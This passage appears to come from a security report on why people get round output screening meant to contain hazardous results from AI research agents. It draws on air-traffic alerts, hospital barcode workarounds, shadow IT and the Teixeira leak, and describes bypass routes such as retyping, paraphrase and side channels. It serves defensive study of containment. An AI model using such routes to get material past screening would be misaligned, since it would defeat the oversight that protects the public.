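Air traffic controllers receive an alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these alerts in en-route control were nuisances.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alerts or respond late after too many false ones. They examined radar data for 497 conflict alerts at five facilities, and 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with higher rates of false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones or respond late. They had often acted before the alert sounded.

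That is good evidence from real work, although a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a modest effect. About half of the alerts were true, a much higher share than a research screen might achieve. Controllers also watch the same aircraft on their own displays, so they can check an alert at a glance and don't depend on it to find a conflict. A reviewer can also check a flag by reading the file, but a long paper may take hours.

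Alerts were much less accurate in West African airspace. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false, mostly because the system displayed one aircraft as two. None of the alerts turned into an incident. Even so, 73% of the 26 controllers surveyed said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, while 27% said they simply suppressed it. The alerts averaged only about one a day, so their number alone is unlikely to have overloaded anyone. The controllers who suppressed them more likely did so because they had come to discount them.

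A high rate of false alarms doesn't always lead people to ignore true ones. Air traffic controllers probably keep checking because a check is quick and a collision would be catastrophic. Reviewers of research outputs also face catastrophic risks, but their checks aren't quick.

### From ignoring a warning to facing a block

Operators can't dismiss a block the way doctors can dismiss a drug alert, so those who distrust the screening abandon their work, appeal to the reviewer or bypass the screening.

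If operators abandon harmless research, the organisation loses it, but containment stays intact. Appeals keep the file inside the process, but they add to the reviewer's queue and delay other people's files. Bypassing the screening breaks containment. Operators submit fewer files whether they abandon work or bypass the screening, so a manager who sees submissions fall can't tell from the log which is happening.

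Habituation matters less for operators than for people who receive warnings, because a block stops the work even if nobody notices it. Overload could matter near a deadline, when an operator has several blocked files and no time to appeal each one. Discounting is probably the main influence. An operator in crop genetics who has never seen a correct block has reason to assume the next one is wrong too, and may feel that taking the file out anyway would do no harm. If discounting is the main influence, bypass should be most common in groups whose blocks are least often correct, and a datacentre could check for this.

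Hospital figures such as the 90% override rate show how far people can lose confidence in a control, but they don't show how many blocked operators would bypass the screen. Overriding an alert takes a second and the hospital permits it, whereas bypassing the screen takes effort, breaks a rule and could get the operator fired.

Some evidence suggests that people who tire of alarms go on to disable them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitors, reports that frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms and, in some cases, to disable or avoid them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with all permission requests turned off.

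Alahmadi and colleagues describe a 2013 attack on the retailer Target, in which attackers installed software on its network to steal customers' card details. A detection tool raised an alarm, which analysts in Bangalore passed to staff in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues consider this a common choice, because false alarms make security teams unwilling to let a tool act by itself and risk interrupting the business.

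People in these cases generally had the power to turn the control off. A datacentre operator does not, so the cases are better evidence that operators would want to bypass screening than that they would break rules to do it. Trials of drug alerts that doctors cannot override, and studies of hospital staff who work around barriers, are closer to the operator's situation.

### When reviewers stop reading

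All three explanations could apply to reviewers. They see the same kind of flag every day, most of the flagged files are harmless, and there may be too many to read. At two hours each, the 54.5 files flagged in a week would take about 109 hours to review, which is nearly three full-time jobs. One reviewer working 40 hours a week would have about 44 minutes per file.

Repeated flags are particularly dangerous. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time it appeared for a patient overrode 88% of its repeats for that patient. An AI agent may produce many drafts of one paper, and the screen may flag the same passage in each. A reviewer who has cleared the first three drafts is likely to clear the fourth quickly, even if the agent has since added a hazardous method.

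A manager couldn't tell from the share of files released whether a reviewer was reading them. In the 1,000-output case, a perfect reviewer would release 91% of the flagged files, and one who approved everything without reading would release 100%. If only 0.05% of outputs were hazardous, the perfect reviewer would release 99%, making the two almost impossible to tell apart. Planting known hazards among the files, as Anthropic did with commands, would show the difference much sooner.

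Tired reviewers may also withhold files without reading them. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how security analysts face pressure both to dismiss alarms and to report them. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissal. But analysts who work for outside clients may report almost every suspicious alarm, because they fear looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Similarly, a reviewer whose manager counts the queue has a reason to release files unread, while one who fears blame has a reason to withhold them. Reviewers who release files unread let hazardous work out through the approved route, with a complete log entry. If they refuse files unread, what should have been a delay becomes a lasting block, and operators have more reason to stop submitting their work.

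## How a blocked task becomes a routine workaround

An operator who takes one blocked file out without review may consider it an exception. The damage grows when this becomes the usual way to finish a job, because hazardous files then leave along with the harmless ones. Studies of offices and hospitals show how such habits form. Many use the word workaround for an unofficial way of completing a task when the official way fails or takes too long. In a datacentre, any workaround that takes content out without the required review is a bypass.

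### From one deadline to normal practice

Suppose the screen flags a paper on Thursday, and the operator has to send it to a conference by Monday. The wait for review is nine days. A form for urgent requests exists, but nobody in the operator's group has heard of it. The operator has read the paper, believes it is harmless and sends it by a route that avoids the screen.

*Usable Security vs. Workflow Realities* (Blythe, Kothari and colleagues, 2018) describes a government establishment where approval for a networked computer account took longer than most summer interns stayed. Interns whose tasks needed a network used unencrypted wi-fi from nearby coffee shops and other businesses, which put at risk the assets that the approval process was meant to protect.

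The conference accepts the paper, and a colleague with a blocked file asks how the operator met the deadline. Sharing the method is a favour, and refusing would be awkward. *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (Koppel, Smith and colleagues) cites fieldwork in which clinicians left a computer logged in for the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. Trust between colleagues may also discourage reporting, because an operator who reports a colleague puts that trust at risk. *Fixing Security Together* (Kirlappos and Sasse, 2017) analysed 208 interviews at two multinationals and identified two trust relationships relevant to security, one between the organisation and its employees and one among the employees.

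The manager sees that the paper went in on time and doesn't ask how. New operators learn the workaround from the people who train them. After enough months without visible harm, the group no longer thinks of the workaround as breaking a rule, which sociologists call the normalisation of deviance. Security staff see only a log with fewer submissions and fewer complaints, which they could easily mistake for an improvement.

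Researchers have documented these stages mostly in separate workplaces. No study appears to follow one workaround from the first breach to general use, so their order is plausible but unproven.

### The compliance budget

The first stage depends on how much trouble the operator will accept before looking for another way. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the actual and anticipated drawbacks and benefits of complying. In their model, people comply until the effort exceeds a limit, called the compliance budget.

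Operators will spend only a limited amount of time on security, and every security task uses some of it. Suppose an operator will accept two hours of security work a week, and logging in, waiting for escorts and obtaining second approvals already take one hour. In the earlier case of 1,000 weekly outputs and 20 operators, each operator has about 2.5 outputs wrongly blocked a week. If each appeal takes 40 minutes, the operator needs 100 minutes for appeals but has only 60. Halving either the number of wrong blocks or the time per appeal would bring the total under two hours. Saving 45 minutes on the other controls would also do so, without any change to the screen.

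These figures are invented, and the real budget is harder to determine. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that summarises the model, the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one and accumulates over tasks. An appeal with no stated end date may therefore use up more goodwill than one that always takes a week. The operator can see some point in the effort a correct block takes, but a wrong block takes the same effort and brings no benefit. Applying the model to wrong blocks is an inference, since it concerns security effort in general.

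The model is weak as an explanation because nobody can directly measure a person's budget, so any breach can be explained afterwards by saying the budget had run out. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure people's security workload first and then see whether those with the heaviest load were the next to break rules. Some effort may also not count against the budget. An operator who seriously believed that a file could help someone make a weapon would probably wait as long as the review took.

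### Shadow security in a multinational company

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) examines what employees do when they can't or won't follow the official policy. It draws on interviews with 118 employees of one multinational, in junior to middle-management jobs in the US and the UK. All 118 understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, so ignorance and indifference explain little of the rule-breaking that many of them described.

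| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| They used an unapproved practice in response to a block | 43 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| Slow IT support led them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They lacked timely access to information they needed | 28 |

One employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems he needed and used other people's logins in the meantime. By the time he got access, he was about to leave. Another employee, whose incoming work files the system sometimes blocked, said a way round the block was "the first trick that was taught to me".

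Employees often tried to keep some protection while breaking the rule. One moved files on an unencrypted memory stick and then deleted them from it. Kirlappos and colleagues call such home-made measures shadow security, by analogy with shadow IT, the use of unapproved tools. An operator might similarly ask a trusted colleague to read a blocked paper before taking it out. The colleague might spot a real hazard, but has no training in what to look for, may want the paper out as much as the operator does, and leaves no record of the check.

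Line managers played a large part in this. Of the 118, 57 said they learned about security by talking with their manager or colleagues, and 29 said managers decided who could have access to data. Yet the three managers who took part had received no security training, and one said that the practices they prescribed were their own ideas, not company directives. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that line managers are complicit in shadow security because, like their staff, they put productivity first. A manager's approval also changes how the people involved see a breach. A new operator, for example, may follow a manager's instructions without knowing that a rule exists.

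Complaints did little to stop workarounds from becoming routine. Eight employees said that nobody seemed to act on the security concerns they reported, and 13 saw no attempt to improve matters. If operators' reports of wrong blocks also seem to be ignored, operators will probably stop making them, and security staff will lose their best source of information about the screen's mistakes.

The counts show how many people raised a subject, so they are poor estimates of how often anything happened. Participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter and received about $40. The interviewers promised anonymity but did not press anyone to admit to breaches, which may have lowered the counts. The blocks mostly held up incoming files that the employees had not yet seen, whereas an operator has often read the blocked result.

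### Barcodes on hospital wards

Evidence from hospitals covers what staff did as well as what they said. Many nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug before giving it, and software checks that the two match the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied how staff bypassed these checks, mainly at a Midwestern teaching hospital and four East Coast hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, interviewed staff and hospital leaders, attended staff meetings, joined an exercise to list ways the process could fail, and analysed a month of software logs.

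A study of barcode scanning for hospital medication found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some nurses skipped a scan, some recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it, and some silenced the alarms. Many of the causes were mundane, such as barcodes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them, wristbands that patients had chewed, flat batteries, and computer carts too big for the room.

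The logs covered 307,698 administrations of medicines. Nurses recorded a drug as given without a confirming scan for 10.3% of medications, and overrode the scan of the patient's identity in 4.2% of cases. They had to give a reason for each override. For 24,620 of the medication overrides they reported only that the scan had failed, and for 5,062 that the barcode was missing or unreadable. They attributed just 35 to scanning being slower or more difficult than other methods. But when the researchers combined all their evidence, they linked that cause to 14 of the 15 workarounds.

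A nurse in a hurry has little reason to write "too slow" in an official record, and some of the shortcuts were never recorded as overrides. Nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, door frames and belt rings and scanned those, so the software recorded a normal scan although nobody had checked the patient's wrist. A datacentre's log could be misleading in the same way if operators learned to describe their files so that the screen passed them, because the entries would look complete even though the review had been of little value.

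A control can protect people even while staff routinely work around it. Over a later 12-month period, the barcode system issued 23,828 alerts about a wrong drug or patient that apparently led staff to change what they were doing. That is nearly four for every 1,000 times that a nurse gave a drug or identified a patient.

The 10.3%, like the override rates for drug alerts, is a poor guide to how many operators would bypass output screening, partly because a nurse may have a sick patient waiting, whereas a late paper is rarely an emergency. The findings about causes and records apply better to output screening because they depend less on what is at stake. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review, still found that a poor fit with clinical work could easily undermine the benefits of barcodes.

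### Passwords and automatic logouts

For a study of computer access, Koppel, Smith, Blythe and Kothari interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, along with 19 security and IT specialists. The researchers conclude that security workarounds in healthcare are "the norm, rather than the exception", and that in most settings they go unpunished and unnoticed. Staff often teach the workarounds as correct practice. The study describes many cases but does not measure how common each one is.

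One doctor's clinic had a dictation system that logged him out after five minutes. Logging back in took a minute, and he estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day doing it. That one control could have used up his compliance budget, the total effort he was willing to put into security. At another hospital, medical teams had made a workaround part of how they worked by expecting their most junior member to keep everyone's computers from logging out.

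Blythe and colleagues report cases closer to output screening. Some users boasted of getting data they considered essential past software meant to stop it from leaving. A security officer at an organisation with several classification levels feared that employees would connect networks meant to stay separate, simply to make their work easier. The boasts may be exaggerated, and the officer described a fear, not an event, but both suggest that isolation alone doesn't remove the pressure to bypass controls.

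Strict controls don't always produce workarounds. The New York Stock Exchange logs out all its users shortly after 5 pm, a rule that would annoy people in many offices. Blythe and colleagues say it works as expected there because trading has finished for the day. The rule therefore interrupts hardly anything that people need to do.

### Why "no one is harmed" sounds convincing

People who break a rule they broadly accept usually go on believing in it but find a reason why it doesn't apply this time. Criminologists call this neutralisation. Common reasons are that no one is harmed, they have no choice, or other people depend on the result.

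Most of the employees who described a workaround in interviews with Kirlappos and colleagues seemed to know that it was insecure, but justified it by saying that the approved method was impossible or took unreasonably long. The man with the unencrypted memory stick admitted that his method "isn't perfect". Hospital staff usually justify workarounds by pointing to the patient's needs. The subtitle of the study of computer access presents this as a choice between a password and a dead patient. An operator who works on new medicines could make a similar argument.

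People can also change what they count as a breach. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, includes a study in which nurses avoided having to report errors by redefining what an error was. An operator could likewise decide that a brief summary of a blocked paper doesn't count as an output.

Repeated false positives make the first excuse, "no one is harmed," much more believable. In most workplaces, people who say this have little evidence for it, but an operator whose last 30 blocked files were all harmless has some. If 1% of a group's blocked files are hazardous, anyone in the group who says "this one is harmless" will be right 99 times out of 100.

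The excuse fails when many people use it. If the group takes out 100 blocked files, each with a 1% chance of being hazardous, the chance that at least one is hazardous is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If each file has a 9% chance, the figure is about 61% after only ten files. Operators might reduce this risk somewhat by taking out only files they had read and judged safe, though nobody would have checked that judgement.

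Operators won't quickly learn from experience to distrust the excuse, either. When an operator takes out a harmless paper, nothing happens, and the excuse seems stronger next time. When the paper is hazardous, nothing may happen for years, and any harm will probably occur far away and be hard to trace. Hospitals tend to find out sooner when a workaround causes harm. Koppel and colleagues mention a doctor who couldn't find a drug in the hospital's list and typed the order into a box that the staff who needed it couldn't see, and the patient lost half his stomach. They also mention a technician who used a doctor's PIN to create fake patient reports, which shows that a malicious insider can exploit the same lapses as honest staff.

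### The deterrence view

A simpler explanation of the same behaviour is deterrence, the view that people break rules when they don't expect to be caught or when the penalty is too small to matter. Almost every job has irritating rules, so on this view differences in enforcement, rather than irritation, explain why staff follow some and ignore others.

The competing explanations fit into one inequality. An operator who weighs up the decision will bypass the screen when

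B > qS + G

where B is the benefit of having the file now, q is the operator's estimate of the chance of being caught, S is how bad the penalty would be, and G is guilt. Delays and wrong blocks raise B. Neutralisation lowers G. Deterrence works through q and S. If the operator feels no guilt and sees a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be 100 times as bad as the delay to prevent the bypass by itself. The explanations are therefore compatible, and the dispute is about which of these quantities varies most in practice.

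The hospital findings can't show whether weak enforcement or friction better explains workarounds. The workarounds there went mostly unnoticed and unpunished, which fits the deterrence view quite well, but the hospitals' systems were also slow and awkward. Both explanations predict plenty of workarounds under those conditions.

Kirlappos and colleagues argue that tougher enforcement is unworkable, because monitoring is expensive, too many employees break the rules to discipline them all, and heavy-handed enforcement sets staff against the security team. They did not test this. The argument is weaker for a datacentre with 20 vetted operators than for a multinational, because an organisation can watch 20 people closely. Blythe and colleagues cite a game-theory model by Dey and colleagues in which enforcement alone did not prevent circumvention, though that result depends on the model's assumptions.

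Penalties can also push people towards worse methods. John Deere used its licence agreement and built-in software to restrict tractor repairs to authorised workshops, which could leave a farmer without a machine for days at a critical time. Blythe and colleagues report that a growing number of farmers bought altered software from Ukraine to make repairs locally without fear that the company would disable their tractors. Unknown hackers then had control of the equipment. Similarly, if a datacentre punished the most visible kind of bypass, operators might switch to a kind it couldn't detect.

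### Which studies can tell the explanations apart

Interviews are a poor way to tell whether staff bypass a control because of friction or because enforcement is weak. "The system was too slow" is a more respectable reason to give than "I knew nobody would check." The interviews by Beautement and colleagues, by Kirlappos and colleagues, and in the study of computer access may therefore overstate the role of friction, even if everyone spoke sincerely.

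Observation shows more directly what people do. The nurses in the barcode study used workarounds even though they knew someone was watching, which Koppel and colleagues point out should have made them follow the rules more closely. The software also recorded every override with the nurse's stated reason. A low chance of detection can't explain overrides that nurses entered in the record themselves, although a lack of punishment could. Changes to the software and to hospital policies reduced several workarounds, which supports friction as an explanation, but the study gives no figures for the reduction and had no comparison group.

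Observers can miss a workaround once it has become normal. Koppel and colleagues acknowledge that some workarounds may have become accepted "best practices", which their study would not have counted. In four Dutch hospitals, researchers disguised their observation so that being watched would not change how staff behaved. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* used those observations, from 2014 to 2016, to look for conditions associated with workarounds. That design can show where workarounds are most common, but a fair test of whether enforcement deters them also needs wards that differ in enforcement.

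The clearest test would vary friction and deterrence separately. A datacentre could promise some groups a review within two days and keep the usual queue for the rest, then run frequent random audits in half of each set. If friction matters most, fast reviews should reduce bypass whether or not audits are frequent, whereas frequent audits should reduce it even where the queue stays long if deterrence matters most.

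The bypasses would be difficult to count. More frequent audits catch a larger share of them, so the recorded number could rise while the true number fell. The datacentre would need a measure that worked equally well in every group, such as checking the results in all the groups' outside papers and talks against the release log. Without such a measure, the available evidence supports friction as one reason staff first look for a way round a control. It is also compatible with weak enforcement being one reason they keep using the workaround.

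## Retyping and paraphrasing blocked results

Output screening controls files, but an operator who has read a blocked paper can pass on the result from memory while the file stays in the holding area. The operator might retype the text more or less word for word, or paraphrase it aloud or in writing. Both bypass the screening, because the new version never goes through it. A more accurate screen would give operators fewer reasons to do this, but it couldn't stop them.

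### What the new copy leaves behind

When a reviewer releases the liver paper from the earlier example, the file keeps its history, including which agent wrote it, what data it used and how many drafts came before. The release log links the paper to the reviewer's decision, so security staff can trace who approved it if someone later finds a hazard.

A retyped copy has no history or log entry, so the log still lists the paper as blocked even though its content has bypassed screening. The copy also has no link to the review, so if the reviewer later decides to withhold the paper or release it without one section, nobody will know to apply that decision to the copy. Retyping does preserve the wording, so someone who suspects a leak can compare an outside document with the blocked file and find matching sentences.

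Paraphrasing also removes the original wording. Suppose the draft reports that, in nine mice on the highest dose, liver cells made the missing protein at 38% of the normal level for 12 weeks, and that two of the mice developed inflammation. The operator tells a colleague over lunch that the treatment restores about a third of the protein in mice. A search for the draft's wording would not find that remark. The remark also omits the dose, the number of animals, the duration and the inflammation, so the colleague can't judge how good the result is.

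| | Released file | Retyped copy | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| File history | Yes | No | No |
| Entry in the release log | Yes | No | No |
| Link to the review decision | Yes | No | No |
| Wording that a later check could match | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Exact values and caveats | Yes | Mostly | Often lost |

A paraphrase may be less dangerous than the paper because it loses detail, and working instructions often depend on exact values. But the operator leaves out whatever seems unimportant to the listener, which may not be the hazardous part. The harm a vague version could do also depends on who hears it. Knowing only that a certain method works might not help a novice, but it might be all a well-equipped laboratory needs.

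### How much a person can carry

Human effort limits how much staff can take out by either route. An operator who types 40 words a minute could copy a 200-word key finding in five minutes and an 8,000-word paper in a little over three hours. At two seconds per value, copying a table of 50,000 values would take about 28 hours, and copying a model's 100 billion weights would take more than 6,000 years. Large datasets and model weights can therefore leave only as files, and bulk removal of files calls for different safeguards.

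The limit depends on size, which is a poor guide to danger. A dataset may be far too large to copy, but a sentence explaining what the data show is easy to remember. The hardware limit in the SL5 draft has the same weakness, since it slows the export of weights only because they are so large.

Code falls in between. An operator could remember the idea behind a program and write a new version outside, but a long program would take days to retype, and a small mistake could stop it from working.

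### Guarding files and guarding ideas

The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights because a thief who fails to get the code for a training method might still get the idea by talking to a developer.

Other things being equal, they argue, small and simple insights are harder to protect because one person can memorise them. An insight's value also seems to have no strong link to how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models. Experts at RAND's workshop said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a party conversation.

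The 20 participating experts rated human and organisational weaknesses as highly feasible ways to obtain insights, even for the least capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count accidental disclosures by employees, in conversation or in conference talks, among the major risks, and conclude that technical controls alone cannot deal with them. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of anything. They expect the strictest versions to disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions have to cover people and conversations as well as a server.

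These are expert judgements of what could happen and don't show how often ideas leak. The study is also about theft, whereas an operator who repeats a blocked result may not be dealing with a thief. Still, the argument should apply to scientific results that are short, easy to remember and useful without the original file. It is weaker for laboratory methods that depend on many exact conditions or on practical skill, which are harder to pass on in conversation.

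### A rule against talking

OpenSAFELY, a secure service for research on patient records, has the same difficulty. Researchers can see their results on its server before trained checkers approve them for release. OpenSAFELY's *Requesting release of research outputs* tells researchers not to share unreleased results in any form. It explicitly forbids talking about the results, letting someone look over their shoulder, copying them onto paper or into an email, and sharing or recording the screen.

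The service also limits the files it releases, normally to 16 MB and 5,000 rows per table. A 16 MB file can hold more than two million words of plain text, so the size limit doesn't protect a short result. The sharing rule does, but only if researchers follow it. The rule shows that the service takes this route seriously, but not how many researchers talk about their results anyway.

OpenSAFELY asks researchers to request release mainly for final results, so that its checkers can respond quickly. Interim results, which are often the ones researchers most want to discuss, therefore usually stay unreleased. The service allows a small number of releases for discussion with outside collaborators, which should reduce some of the pressure to bypass the checks.

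A datacentre could adopt the same rule, but operators might find it harder to keep. An operator would have to stay quiet for good about a paper the reviewer has permanently withheld, and may believe the decision was wrong, whereas a researcher who expects to publish an approved table next month only has to stay quiet until then.

### The Teixeira case

Jack Teixeira, a computer specialist who maintained classified workstations in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence on the social media platform Discord. A federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, 2023) gives the FBI's assessment that he started as early as February 2022. By this account, he posted text he had typed out for most of a year before he began posting photographs of documents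 around January 2023.

Official records differ on how closely the text followed the originals. An FBI agent's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023) refers to "paragraphs of text" and to transcription. In *United States v. Teixeira*, the judge, Talwani (2023), cites the same affidavit but calls the posts summaries. Teixeira may well have both transcribed and summarized. Nearly all the photographed documents bore classification markings, but typed text has them only if the writer adds them. Talwani also notes the government's claim that Teixeira boasted in November 2022 of having "plausible deniability" about posting classified material.

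In September 2022 a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. Someone told him to shred the note, but nobody read it or checked that he had shredded it. The next month he used what appeared to be top-secret information to answer questions at a briefing, and claimed it was also available from open sources. His superiors warned him more than once, but some members of the unit who knew about his behaviour did not report the full details to security officials because they feared an overreaction. According to the Inspector General, a proper report could have ended the disclosures several months earlier.

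A Discord user told the FBI that Teixeira said he had started taking documents home to photograph because he was afraid of being caught transcribing them at work. If that is accurate, the risk of being seen copying text did not stop him, and the photographs may have let him take more material with less effort. A datacentre that watched only for note-taking could push a determined operator to make the same switch.

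The photographs also made Teixeira easier to trace. Lueckenhoff reports that an agency's access logs showed he had opened one of the documents about a day before another user reposted its contents. The FBI also had that user's account and Discord's billing records. The access logs recorded who had read the document, which a release log would not do. If a blocked result turned up outside a datacentre, security staff could use a similar log to see which operators had opened the file, though it would help less if the whole group had read it.

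After Teixeira's arrest, prosecutors argued in the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) that foreign adversaries would seek out anything he still had access to "or knowledge of". They cited a Maryland court that had considered another defendant dangerous because of "information, knowledge he possesses". They also relied on the risk that Teixeira would flee and on evidence that he had destroyed devices. Talwani kept him in custody. An organisation that confiscates an operator's laptop still can't take back the results the operator has read.

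Teixeira's case shows that a person can take serious secrets out of a secure building as typed text for months. But it is poor evidence about how staff respond when harmless work is blocked, because he was not waiting for a reviewer and the material had nothing to do with his job. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, attributes his conduct to a wish to impress friends online.

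### Screening what people write from memory

US security agencies try to screen paraphrase directly. Under prepublication review, current and former staff must submit certain writings before publishing them, so that the agency can remove secrets. The CIA's agreement has no end date and covers any form of writing on intelligence matters, even fiction, and the agency's regulations also cover talks. Because the duty depends on what staff have learned, it applies even if they have never taken a document home.

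Five former employees challenged the system in court. Judge Niemeyer's opinion for the appeal court, *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), sets out their allegations and the agencies' rules. The CIA aims to finish most reviews within 30 days, and the National Security Agency within 25. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA employee, said that his reviews typically took less than two months but that one book took eleven months.

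The authors also complained of over-blocking. Richard Immerman said that some of the cuts to his history of the CIA removed information that government agencies had already published. After he appealed, he was able to print about 80% of the text that the agencies had first removed. The share that was wrongly blocked may be lower, because the agencies may have given way on some borderline passages, and this is one author's account of one book.

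Timothy Edgar, by contrast, accepted cuts he thought unjustified, because he wanted to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. If operators behave like him, a datacentre that uses appeals to count its wrong blocks will underestimate them. Edgar also said that the duty had discouraged him from writing some pieces.

Some authors skip prepublication review. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine Corps officer, published a memoir about misogyny, racism and sexual violence in the military without submitting it, and had no plans to submit future work. A memoir on those subjects may contain no secrets, but no reviewer could check before it was published. Frank Snepp, a former CIA agent, had earlier published a book about the agency's activities without submitting it, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits.

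The agencies argued that the five had shown no reasonable fear of writing, and that an author who disliked a particular decision could challenge it in court. The appeal court let the case proceed but ruled for the agencies on the main question. The authors had freely signed agreements to submit their work. The agencies needed to see a wide range of writing to catch secrets that authors might reveal by accident, and Niemeyer compares the process to a funnel that takes in a lot and removes little. He adds that a former official who repeats a rumour can confirm it. An operator who repeats something that outside scientists had only guessed could likewise confirm it.

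The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a page by the Knight Institute, one of the organisations that brought the case. The courts ruled on the written rules as a whole, without a trial of the authors' allegations, and Niemeyer did not decide whether any review had taken too long. A finding that the system is legally reasonable is little evidence of how many secrets it stops or how many authors ignore it.

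A datacentre that copied the system would also need more reviewers. If each of the 20 operators wrote three slide decks, drafts or long emails a week that touched on the agents' work, reviewers would have 60 items to read on top of the 54.5 flagged files. The system would still miss most conversations, and it would wrongly block some of the added items, which would give operators another reason to avoid review.

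### Ordinary scientific talk

Scientists often talk about their work, and most of that talk does not bypass the screening. An operator who tells a friend that the group studies liver disease has revealed nothing from a blocked paper, unless the topic itself is secret. Reciting the paper's main result does take blocked content out, even if the operator only wants to keep a conversation going.

The line is less clear when the operator uses a blocked result without stating it. Suppose a colleague at another institute describes a planned experiment, and the operator knows from a blocked paper that it will fail. Replying "I wouldn't bother with that" reveals no data, but it may save the colleague a year of work. Saying nothing lets the colleague waste that year, and saying "I can't discuss that" may reveal that the operator knows something relevant.

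An honest operator could easily repeat a withheld result by accident in a talk, a message or a question to an outside AI tool. At 1,000 outputs a week shared among 20 operators, each operator could read 2,600 in a year, of which the screen would have flagged about 140. Few people could say months later which file a particular fact came from, or whether the reviewer had since released that file.

One possible test is whether a withheld output tells the listener something that released or public work would not have. This handles the easy cases reasonably well, but the operator has to apply it on the spot, and it is easy to believe that the information is public anyway. Teixeira said much the same at the briefing, but investigators did not believe that the information was public.

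## Informal channels and unapproved tools

An operator who retypes a blocked result has to retype the next one too. A side channel, an unofficial route that staff keep open for repeated use, saves that effort. Staff may set one up only to get harmless work past the screen, but any other file can pass through it just as easily.

### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Side channels often rely on shadow IT, the tools and services that staff use for work without the organisation's approval. Unapproved AI tools are called shadow AI. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain that departments often need tools faster than the IT department can supply them, and that staff who adopt their own tools are rarely malicious. They cite a review of 107 studies that concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

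Shadow IT doesn't always involve a bypass. For example, no research content leaves unreviewed when an operator plans meetings in an unapproved calendar app. An operator can also bypass the screening without any unapproved tool, by reading out a blocked result over the organisation's own phone system. When an operator puts a blocked file on an unapproved service, the content leaves unreviewed and is then stored where the organisation can't inspect it. The home-made precautions of shadow security may reduce that risk slightly.

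### How a side channel outgrows its purpose

Suppose the screen keeps blocking harmless files from a crop genetics group, and each appeal takes an operator 40 minutes. One operator spends two hours setting up a side channel that takes five minutes per file. This saves 35 minutes per file, so the operator recovers the setup time by the fourth file. In the earlier example of 1,000 weekly outputs, each operator has nearly three files blocked a week and would reach the fourth in less than two weeks.

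By then the operator has already spent the two hours, and only has to compare the side channel's five minutes with the time the approved route takes. If an ordinary submission takes ten minutes to fill in, the side channel is quicker even for files that the screen would have released at once. The operator may therefore stop submitting some files. Neither the screen nor a reviewer has judged those files harmless, and the operator may not have read them closely.

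This operator might not return to screening even if it became more accurate. Fewer wrong blocks would have given the operator less reason to set up the side channel, but once the channel exists, using it is still faster than going through screening.

The average file in the side channel becomes less dangerous as staff start using the channel for files they never submitted for screening, because a blocked file is much more likely to be hazardous than a random one. But operators don't choose files at random. Unsubmitted files also have no flag to give an operator a reason to reread them and perhaps decide not to transfer them. They have no entry in the log, whereas a blocked file at least leaves a copy in the holding area.

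### The blocking of Instagram in China

The best evidence that people extend a workaround to new material comes from internet censorship. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after protests began in Hong Kong. To keep using it, people on the mainland needed a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects them through a computer abroad. A VPN also opens other blocked sites, such as Twitter, which had been inaccessible since 2009. Political scientists used the Instagram block to test for what they call a gateway effect, in which people who get round one restriction go on to cross others.

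The researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users tagged with a location in mainland China in September and October 2014. They also tracked the download rankings of iPhone apps, compared 2.3 million location-tagged Twitter posts from the mainland with 1.8 million from Hong Kong, and counted views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

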